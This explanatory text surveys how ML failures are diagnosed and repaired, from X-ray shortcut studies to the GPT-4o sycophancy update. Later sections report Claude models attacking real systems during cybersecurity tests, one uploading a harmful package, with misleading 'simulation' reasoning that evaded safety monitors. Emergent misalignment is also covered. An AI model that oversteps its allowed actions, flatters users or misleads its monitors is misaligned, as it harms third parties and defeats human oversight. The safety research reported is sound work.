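*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic procedure for a customer-service agent that handles food-delivery orders in seven regions. The agent is a language model with 31 billion weights that follows written instructions, looks up orders through software tools and can take actions such as issuing refunds. A separate, more powerful model does most of the diagnostic work, so the agent never evaluates its own conversations.

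The first step is to confirm that a failure occurred. A low rating, a long conversation or repeated requests for a human can suggest a failure but aren't enough to confirm one. One pass analyses the conversation against the company's rules and ties each conclusion to something in the log, and an independent reviewer then challenges the analysis. Neither can see which version of the agent was running or how other systems scored the conversation, because a judge with that information might learn to rely on it instead of the conversation. The system classifies each case as a confirmed failure, expected behaviour or inconclusive, and keeps a separate category for cases where the review itself broke down.

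One customer in Saudi Arabia complained repeatedly that the money for a cancelled order hadn't come back. The agent never stated the refund's status, and the customer then saw an order from a different restaurant. The lookup tool had returned no order number, and the agent's instructions then allowed it only to ask the customer to pick the order from a list. The reviewer eventually accepted this as expected behaviour, in the sense that the agent had followed its rules, though the customer might reasonably consider it a failure.

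For a confirmed failure, the next step is to list the possible causes and the evidence that would support each one.

| Possible cause | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| The model | The error recurs with the same instructions and working tools |
| The instructions | They are wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent |
| The tools or surrounding software | Data arrives in the wrong format, or a request goes to the wrong place |
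| The judge | The verdict lacks support, or reviewers disagree |
| The infrastructure | A timeout, a missing file or a failed write |

Timing alone isn't enough to identify the cause of a failure. An edit to the instructions the day before may have had nothing to do with it. Likewise, a lack of similar cases in the training data doesn't by itself explain a model's mistake. Where feasible, the system therefore uses controlled replay, in which it reruns the failed case and changes either the model, the instructions or the tools while keeping the others fixed. If that doesn't isolate a cause, the case keeps the label "multiple causes" or "unknown".

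The "unknown" verdict matters because the company retrains the agent on failures that the system attributes to the model. A wrong verdict could train the agent to work around a broken tool. For the same reason, Jiang and colleagues look for the earliest defect in a conversation. If a tool went wrong first, the case goes to the people responsible for it, even if the model made mistakes later, because those decisions were based on bad information.

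### One failure, two possible causes

A second Saudi customer had paid for desserts from one restaurant, but the order was never confirmed. The agent looked up an order from another restaurant, delivered three days earlier, and reported on that instead. When the customer objected, the agent acknowledged that they meant a different order, but the next card still showed the delivered one. The customer clicked "confirm" on it, and the conversation ended with a transfer to a human.

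The reviewer was highly confident that this was a failure, but its cause is much less clear. The lookup tool had repeatedly returned the old order's number, but the agent's instructions prohibited reusing an earlier order after a correction, so the model may also have been at fault. Jiang and colleagues use the case to distinguish confirming a failure from attributing it to a cause, and they don't decide what caused this one.

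An investigator could replay the failure twice. The first replay would correct the tool's reply and keep the same model. If the right order then appears, the tool's error was necessary for the failure. The second replay would restore the original reply and substitute another model. If that model requests the new order instead of reusing the old one, the original model could have prevented the failure. If both results hold, the failure had multiple causes.

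The investigator also has to repeat each replay, because a language model picks its words partly at random. Suppose the original case fails in 30% of runs. If a change has no effect, a single replay will still succeed 70% of the time, but ten replays in a row will all succeed only about 3% of the time. The investigator has to run the unchanged case many times too, to estimate the original failure rate for comparison.

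Changing one factor at a time can miss causes when a failure has more than one. If a bad instruction and a bad tool can each cause the failure alone, repairing only one won't prevent it, so neither appears to be a cause. Testing the factors in combination solves this, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from 4 for two factors to 32 for five.

Jiang and colleagues don't report how often CARE's attributions are right. The agent's rate of confirmed failures fell over five rounds of retraining, which is encouraging, but the software around the model also changed during that period, so the researchers don't credit the whole decline to the model.

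### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

The best-known investigations of medical models examined networks that the researchers had trained themselves. None of the networks described here was in clinical use, so these cases show how to diagnose a fault before it reaches patients.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two sources but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.) The drop signalled a problem, but it had many possible explanations, including differences in the patients and in how they were labelled.

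Pneumonia rates suggested a possible cause of the failure. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other. Ranking patients only by hospital system would give an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. The researchers then trained a network to identify the hospital system from an X-ray, and it was correct more than 99.9% of the time. Heatmaps suggested that it used areas outside the lungs, including corners of the image where technicians place markers.

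This evidence shows that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the network did so. In a stronger test, the researchers built training sets with different gaps in pneumonia rates between the two sources. A larger gap improved the network's measured performance on data from those sources but not on data from the third. One would expect this result if the network was learning to identify the source, though it doesn't show which pixels were responsible.

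In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Many published systems had been trained on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, which makes it very easy for a network to learn to recognize the collection instead of the disease. The networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained this way did very well on held-out X-rays but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

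They used two tools to find out why. Saliency maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. A second network then redrew negative X-rays to look positive, and positive ones to look negative. Comparing each X-ray with its redrawn version showed how the two groups in the data differed, including in the text markers and the position of the shoulders. Redrawn images are useful because a person can see a change in posture or brightness where a heatmap might only highlight the area. But they reflect what the second network learned about the data, so the researchers also edited suspected features in real X-rays and checked that the original network's score changed.

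An outside test set doesn't always reveal a shortcut, as DeGrave and colleagues also pointed out. Chest drains are an example. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues trained networks to detect collapsed lungs using CheXpert, a public collection of X-rays. They tested the networks on CheXpert and on a second collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each test set had 300 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 300 without. The table shows the average AUC for the largest training set.

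| X-rays with a collapsed lung | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All have a drain | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half have a drain | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None has a drain | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The networks scored higher on unfamiliar X-rays with drains (0.81) than on familiar ones without them (0.77). A developer who tested only on an outside set where most patients with collapsed lungs had drains could easily conclude that the model worked well in new hospitals. The shortcut of relying on drains carried over because doctors in both places use them to treat collapsed lungs.

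The table also shows that the networks must have learned something besides how to detect drains, possibly a good deal about lungs. None of the X-rays without a collapsed lung had a drain, so a model that detected only drains would score 1.0 in the first row, 0.75 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The real networks' scores were far from these.

The table also doesn't prove that the drain itself raised the score. Patients with drains may differ from other patients in other ways visible on an X-ray, such as how ill they are or how they were positioned. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues treat the gap as confirmation of the shortcut, and they're probably right, since an earlier study found nearly the same gap with different data. Rescoring an image after removing only the drain, or scoring X-rays that show a drain but no collapsed lung, would settle the question. The researchers say they plan to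 study adding and removing shortcuts.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users quickly noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

Users raised the alarm because OpenAI's own checks had mostly passed. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company's May 2025 post-mortem, automatic evaluations looked good and the users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that could block a release measured flattery, so the company had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results.

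The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment in the post-mortem, each change looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more flattering. In particular, the new reward may have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. This is plausible, since people often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them.

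Restoring the old version removed the behaviour, which showed that something in the update was responsible but not which part. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without the new reward, then without the memory changes, and so on, and also test combinations if the changes did act together. The post-mortem reports no such experiment, and its wording is suitably cautious. It says that the memory feature sometimes made flattery worse but that there was no evidence of a general effect.

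None of the attribution methods described earlier would have cheaply shown which training change caused the flattery. Latent attribution can identify a feature that produces flattery inside a model, but not the training change that strengthened that feature. Replaying training costs far more than replaying a conversation, and a company that can restore the old version has little commercial reason to pay for it.

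### Three faults in serving Claude

Later that year, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Some suspected the company of quietly running a weaker model to save money. Anthropic's September 2025 report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, traced the trouble to three faults in the systems that run the models, whose weights hadn't changed.

- **Requests sent to the wrong servers.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change in how the company balanced its traffic then made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share was 16%.
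- **Corrupted output.** A faulty setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a few Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- **A compiler fault.** New code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Sometimes the most probable word simply dropped out of consideration.

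The faults overlapped, and each affected different models and kinds of hardware, so some users reported a sharp decline while others saw none. Anthropic's ordinary evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, which made the failures hard to reproduce.

The traffic change increased the number of requests that reached the wrong servers, but the routing fault that sent them there was more than three weeks older. Because complaints rose after the change, an investigator who looked only at the timing would have reversed it, seen complaints fall and left the fault in place.

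The compiler fault was the hardest to diagnose. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers reduced the fault to a short program that returned correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on the specialised chip. This controlled replay used the same code and input on different hardware, which left little doubt about the cause.

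Explaining the model would have been a waste of time here. An engineer who ran integrated gradients on a working copy would have been explaining an answer that copy wouldn't have given. Before using any tool that looks inside a model, it makes sense to check that the failure recurs when the same weights run on a different, trusted system.

### Claude models that acted against real systems

In 2026 several Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic analysed four of these incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. In each, an outside partner had built an exercise in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

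Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts with internet access, and a fourth incident turned up in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

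Anthropic first concluded, on 30 July, that these were closer to operational failures. In their written reasoning, the models had kept describing the internet as a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September it had withdrawn this explanation and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements.

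The configuration error was still a cause of the incidents, which Anthropic thinks wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But the error doesn't explain why a model used its internet access in this way. The September assessment concentrates on that question. Most of its experiments concern Claude Mythos 5, the model whose conduct worried the company most because it had uploaded a harmful package to a public software library.

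### Asking the model and editing its transcript

Anthropic first searched the model's written reasoning for places where it addressed evidence that the internet was real. It then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each of the model's actions, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the output as a sign of a real system for only about 1% of its actions. It had described the output as part of a simulation for 72% and did not address whether it was real for 27%.

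The comparison is a little unfair, because the copies were asked directly and the original wasn't. That might explain the 27%, but hardly the 72%. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, and something in the context led the model to interpret it differently.

The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of answers. The figure fell to around 15% after about 250 actions, and later to close to zero. It rose again to about 40% after the software summarized the transcript, which might suggest that the accumulated text had been lowering it. But the evidence is weak, because the figure had fallen after an earlier summary.

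The answers also depended on how the question was put. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its reply was a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise. A diagnosis based on asking the model what it had believed would therefore depend partly on the wording.

Edited replays provide stronger evidence about cause. The investigators cut the transcript off at a chosen point, changed the text just before that point, and had the model continue from there many times. A language model then judged whether each continuation still included the action being investigated. The table shows the main replays.

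| Change to the transcript | What the model did next |
|---|---|
| Added technical signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the plan | Said that it might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Added a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |
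| Added a reminder to stay within the exercise, immediately before the next action | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |
| Added no reminder | Never stopped |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis. If the model had attacked because it believed the internet was a simulation, making it doubt this should have reduced the attacks. Its behaviour hardly changed, even though its statements changed a great deal. The second row complicates this conclusion, because a flat statement did stop the original plan. Perhaps the model needed certainty before it would stop, but even then its stated belief doesn't explain well what it did while it was unsure.

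Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model tends to continue whatever it has been doing, and the last three rows fit this. But the experiment moved the reminder further back and added more of the model's own activity at the same time, so distance alone might have weakened the reminder. Putting neutral text between the reminder and the next action would separate the two explanations. Still, the share of runs that stopped fell from 90% to 55% after a single turn, and one turn of distance seems unlikely to matter so much in such a long transcript.

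Replays also showed that similar incidents can have different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked significantly less often. A third model, which Anthropic uses for internal research, had stopped by itself once it realised that the internet was real. When the investigators resampled it, however, it carried on in most runs, so a single transcript, good or bad, shows only one of many possible outcomes.

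Anthropic had less success finding an origin in training. It found examples of the same biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards successful answers, but they didn't become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment training reduced the behaviour on a separate test, which shows that more such training helps but not that a lack of it was the original cause. Anthropic says it found no single root cause, the equivalent of CARE's "unknown".

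These replays are limited because they continue a transcript in which the model has already misbehaved, another Claude model invents the replies from the outside world, and people couldn't check every grade. Anthropic says it trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides of a comparison. It has also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate with access to the transcripts and staff, which is important when a company is diagnosing its own product.

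### A second inquiry into the same model

The security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a separate incident after noticing unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems on 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5.

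If those 43 runs belong to the same 122, the other models account for one case in 79 runs. The task was the same, so the model was probably an important factor. The other models weren't necessarily better behaved, though, because a less capable model might never have got far enough to do any damage. Internet access was deliberate here, so a configuration error can't be blamed.

AISI (2026) explains in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that, after looking at security, it investigated how alignment failures had contributed to the incident. It rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and ran models through it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 again often reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked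 directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

This resembles Anthropic's finding that signs of a real target changed Mythos 5's statements but hardly changed its actions. But answers to direct questions are weaker evidence than the results of an edited replay, because the question may bring up harm that wouldn't otherwise have entered the model's reasoning.

Both investigations suggest that the model's claim that it was in a simulation doesn't adequately explain its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even when the model writes in its reasoning that the situation isn't real.

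The same ambiguity affects the newer models. In Anthropic's simulated version of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are more aware of being tested. The drop from 80% to 30% is compatible with either explanation. The newer models caused harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. To separate the explanations, investigators would need a simulation that the newer models mistake for the real world, which gets harder to build as models improve.

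### When written reasoning stops being enough

A model's misleading reasoning can fool automatic monitors as well as human investigators. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One of the team's main aims is to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, partly because recent incidents raised questions about what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its context drove the decision. The other reason is that Claude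 Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

So far, tools that read a model's internal activity have played a supporting role. In the Mythos 5 inquiry, Anthropic used one tool that describes the activity in sentences and another that scores how closely it matches single words. The sentences can include invented details and single words can't express much, so the investigators gave most weight to cases where both tools agreed on an idea. The results weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Such hints can help investigators choose which replay to run next, but they rejected the July diagnosis mainly because the model kept behaving the same way after they changed what it saw.

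## Repairing a fault and checking the repair

The right repair depends on the cause. Engineers can fix a broken tool or rewrite ambiguous instructions without changing the model, but they need to correct wrong labels before the next training run.

Shortcuts are harder to repair, because the model has to stop relying on one feature and start relying on another. The simplest approach is to remove the feature from the data, as the crowd workers did when they deleted irrelevant words from the newsgroup posts. But engineers can't crop the background out of every photograph of a waterbird. In such cases, they can add counterexamples, such as photographs of waterbirds on land, or change how they train the model.

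### Penalising attributions in the wrong place

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, have a person mark the parts of each input that shouldn't matter, and then penalise the network for being sensitive to them. Their training loss has three terms:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

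The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the network assigns to label $k$ for input $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ of input $n$ should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. For the ship model, it would be 1 for the pixels under the watermark. The derivative is a gradient attribution, so the loss rises whenever a small change to those pixels would shift the network's output. The third term discourages large weights.

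The researchers tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. During training the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the penalty on the squares, the network scored about 96% on the test images, the same as it does on digits without squares.

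$\lambda_1$ is hard to choose because the setting with the best held-out accuracy may leave the shortcut in place. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal. Marking inputs takes work, but not every input needs a mark. On a toy dataset, the network switched rules after they marked about 5% of the images, or only 50 images if every training batch included some of the marked ones.

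The method requires someone to know the shortcut and mark it with a mask, which isn't possible for a blur or the type of scanner. The gradient can also be close to zero where the output has levelled off, so a network might satisfy the penalty and still depend on the marked pixels.

If nobody knows what shortcut a network has learned, the researchers suggest marking the features it relies on most and training a second network that has to avoid them. On the digits, the second network already ignored the squares. An expert still has to decide which network relies on better features, because if the first network was sound, the same procedure would push the second away from the right ones.

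### Reweighting groups and retraining the last layer

Another family of repairs needs examples labelled by group, usually with one group for each combination of label and suspect feature. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, has four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land, so a network can get nearly all of them wrong and still have high average accuracy.

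Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replace the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta\, \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The method, called Group DRO, made almost no difference on two of their three datasets when they trained the networks in the usual way. A large network can memorise the few examples in a rare group. The training loss is then close to zero for every group, which leaves little for the new objective to improve.

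The remedy was to stop the network from memorising. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% whether the network was trained with Group DRO or the average loss. With early stopping, it rose to 88.3% with Group DRO and fell to 25.0% with the average loss. Average accuracy was 1 to 3 percentage points lower with Group DRO.

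Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network that relies on a shortcut may already have learned the features it needs. One network trained on Waterbirds scored 73.8% on its worst group, but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the network's earlier layers and trains a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the published figure for Group DRO, and it takes only minutes. DFR can fail if the earlier layers never learned the right feature, which is most likely when the shortcut is always correct in training and much simpler than the real task.

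DFR also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%. That average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the background usually predicts the correct label. A team that accepted only repairs that raise held-out accuracy would have rejected DFR.

### Comparing the repairs on small datasets

Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods under harsher conditions. They used five image datasets, four of them in two versions, which gave nine tests. The shortcuts were the brightness of a background, the opacity of a watermark, a person's gender, the colour cast of a hospital's tissue slides, and the size of an ovarian follicle. Except for the follicles, each test had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and the rarest group had eight images for training and two for validation. The score is the average of the accuracies on the four groups, and the last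 column shows the average score over the nine tests.

| Method | What it does | What it needs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | | 64.7% |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on balanced groups | Group labels for a small set | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | Retrains the whole network for the worst group | Group labels for all images | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction from the network's internal activity | A sample of images labelled for the shortcut | 75.2% |
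| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | A sample of images labelled for the shortcut | 78.9% |
| CFKD | Adds generated counterexamples | A teacher to judge the generated images | 84.1% |

RR-ClArC applies the attribution penalty to a direction in the network's internal activations instead of to pixels, so it can handle shortcuts that a mask can't mark, such as a colour cast. CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation) uses an image generator to edit each picture until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then decides whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the edit probably altered only the shortcut, and CFKD adds the edited picture to the training data with its original label.

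CFKD scored highest in six of the nine tests, and it doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut in advance. But the teacher in this study was a second network trained on balanced data, which a team with a real shortcut problem wouldn't have. A human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 edited images per dataset. CFKD also didn't improve results on one version of the tissue slides, and the researchers couldn't work out why. Bender is one of CFKD's inventors, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be useful.

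The ranking probably understates how well DFR can work. Its inventors recommend retraining on data the network hasn't seen, but here it had to reuse training images, usually 32 of them, which the network had mostly memorised. On the follicles, where it had 372 images, DFR came second and raised the score from 72.5% to 82.7%.

The dependence on labels is a bigger problem than the choice of method. The researchers tried to find the groups with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, but got usable labels in only five of the nine tests, and even those took a lot of manual work by people who knew what they were looking for. With the blond-hair photographs, SpRAy sorted the pictures by background colour instead of gender. In the five usable tests, replacing the true labels with SpRAy's lowered the average scores of the four methods that need labels by about 1 to 4 points. Some individual results were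 much worse. For the follicles, the version of RR-ClArC that did best on validation data scored 68.8% on the test images, lower than the unrepaired network.

### When one repair disturbs another

A repair can also damage behaviour unrelated to the fault. Suppose a sentiment model treats any mention of a religion as negative, and someone adds neutral sentences with religious words to its training data. The model might learn that every sentence with such a word is neutral, and misclassify "I love Islam". Software engineers guard against this with regression testing, which means rerunning the old tests after every change, but a fixed suite covers only the cases that somebody thought of.

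*Collaborative Development of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) presents CoDev, which was built to search for the missing cases. Each user teaches the model one "concept", such as the rule that religion doesn't imply sentiment.

1. The user writes a few labelled examples.
2. CoDev trains a small local model on these examples alone, and the main model on these plus everything else.
3. GPT-3 writes similar examples, starting from those on which the two models disagree most.
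4. The user labels the new disagreements and discards examples that don't belong to the concept.
5. CoDev retrains both models and repeats the search until it finds no more disagreements.

When the two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so each label the user gives for such an input is useful. The paper illustrates how disagreements arise with a model that multiplies three features by three weights, adds the results, and learns the smallest weights that fit its data. The new concept has one example, (1, 1, 0), with the answer 2, so the local model learns the weights (1, 1, 0). The main model must also fit an older example, (0, 1, 1), with the answer 2, so it learns (2/3, 4/3, 2/3). Both models fit the new example exactly, but for the input (0, 0, 1) the local model predicts 0 and the main model predicts 2/3. If the user confirms that 0 is correct, the main model's weights become (0,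 2, 0) and the two models agree on that input.

The main and local models can agree on a wrong answer, so CoDev sometimes samples cases where they agree. After each new concept, it compares the updated main model with the local models for all the earlier concepts and asks for labels only where they newly disagree.

The researchers tried CoDev on a model that detects duplicate questions. AdaTest users had already repaired six concepts in this model, stopping only when new failures became hard to find. CoDev quickly found about five more kinds of bug in each concept, with many failures of each kind.

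They also measured interference between repairs. The first concept was that "not" plus an antonym preserves a question's meaning, and the second was that an added modifier, like "accredited" before "photographer", changes it. They trained one model on the first concept and another on both, then labelled 50 sentences, all from the first concept, on which the models disagreed. With AdaTest's data, adding the second concept broke 24 of these and fixed 2. With CoDev's data, it broke 7 and fixed 5. The remaining sentences were invalid or had no clear label. The sample contains only cases where the answer changed, so these figures aren't overall failure rates, and the paper tested just two pairs of concepts this way.

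A third experiment shows how a model can learn a new shortcut from added training data. The researchers started with ten product reviews in which every mention of battery life was positive and every mention of skin was negative. Adding more reviews with the same bias raised accuracy on biased reviews from 86.7% to 98.6%, but lowered it on a full range of battery and skin reviews from 82.6% to 80.7%. Testing this repair only on biased reviews would have missed the drop. Adding the same number of examples chosen by CoDev instead raised accuracy on the full range to 94.5%.

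### What an adequate check contains

For the ship model, a check on a repair would need four sets of cases:

- **The original failure.** Rerun the unmarked ships that the model missed, many times each if its output is partly random.
- **Fresh cases of the same kind.** Use unmarked ships that played no part in the repair, and put the watermark on pictures without ships. Other agencies' marks belong here too, because the model may have unlearned only one logo.
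- **Unrelated behaviours.** Rerun the old tests and compare the answers case by case. In CoDev's second pair of concepts, AdaTest's data broke 18 sentences and fixed 18, which would have left the accuracy on that sample unchanged.
- **Data from another source.** Collect photographs from somewhere that doesn't share the first collection's habits, and report accuracy for each group. As the chest drains showed, a second source can share the shortcut, so somebody has to check that it doesn't.

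A team should not use any of these cases to choose between candidate repairs. If it tries 50 versions and keeps the one that scores best, it needs new cases to measure how good that version is.

### Repairs to language models

Language models are harder to check because their possible behaviours are so varied. One encouraging repair comes from OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, in which bad training in one narrow area makes a model misbehave more broadly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Misaligned answers to their 44 test prompts fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced the figure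 to 0.5%.

The repair was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the health advice may have suppressed the general misbehaviour without removing the tendency that caused it. Wang and colleagues say their results don't show that light retraining can fix every kind of misalignment. Their model had acquired its fault in one short, known training run, while a fault in a commercial model could come from any stage of a much longer process.

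Changing an internal feature can have a similar effect. Subtracting the direction of a "toxic persona" latent suppressed the misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, reports the opposite approach of restoring a latent that the bad training had weakened. The researchers call it the "assistant persona" latent because it is most active at the start of the assistant's replies. Strengthening it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all their misaligned models. But it also pushes answers towards clear, neutral, practical advice and away from whimsy. That might make a model worse at fiction, which scores for misalignment and incoherence wouldn't measure.

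A repaired model can pass the standard questions and still misbehave in other contexts, which is the strongest reason for caution about all these repairs. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the usual test questions, but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt asked for the reply as a Python string, a format that resembles the original coding tasks.

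Mixing good and bad data from the start had the same weakness. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the ordinary questions and 22.3% of the time with the Python format. The researchers also trained a model on a mix of ordinary recipes and poisonous ones that always contained fish. It never gave a misaligned answer to someone bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

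Dubiński and colleagues still consider such repairs worthwhile, because they reduce bad behaviour even when the cue is present. But a check on these models has to include prompts that resemble the bad training data. Researchers can easily write such prompts in an experiment, because they chose the data. A company that doesn't know which examples caused the fault would first have to trace them or guess at the cues.
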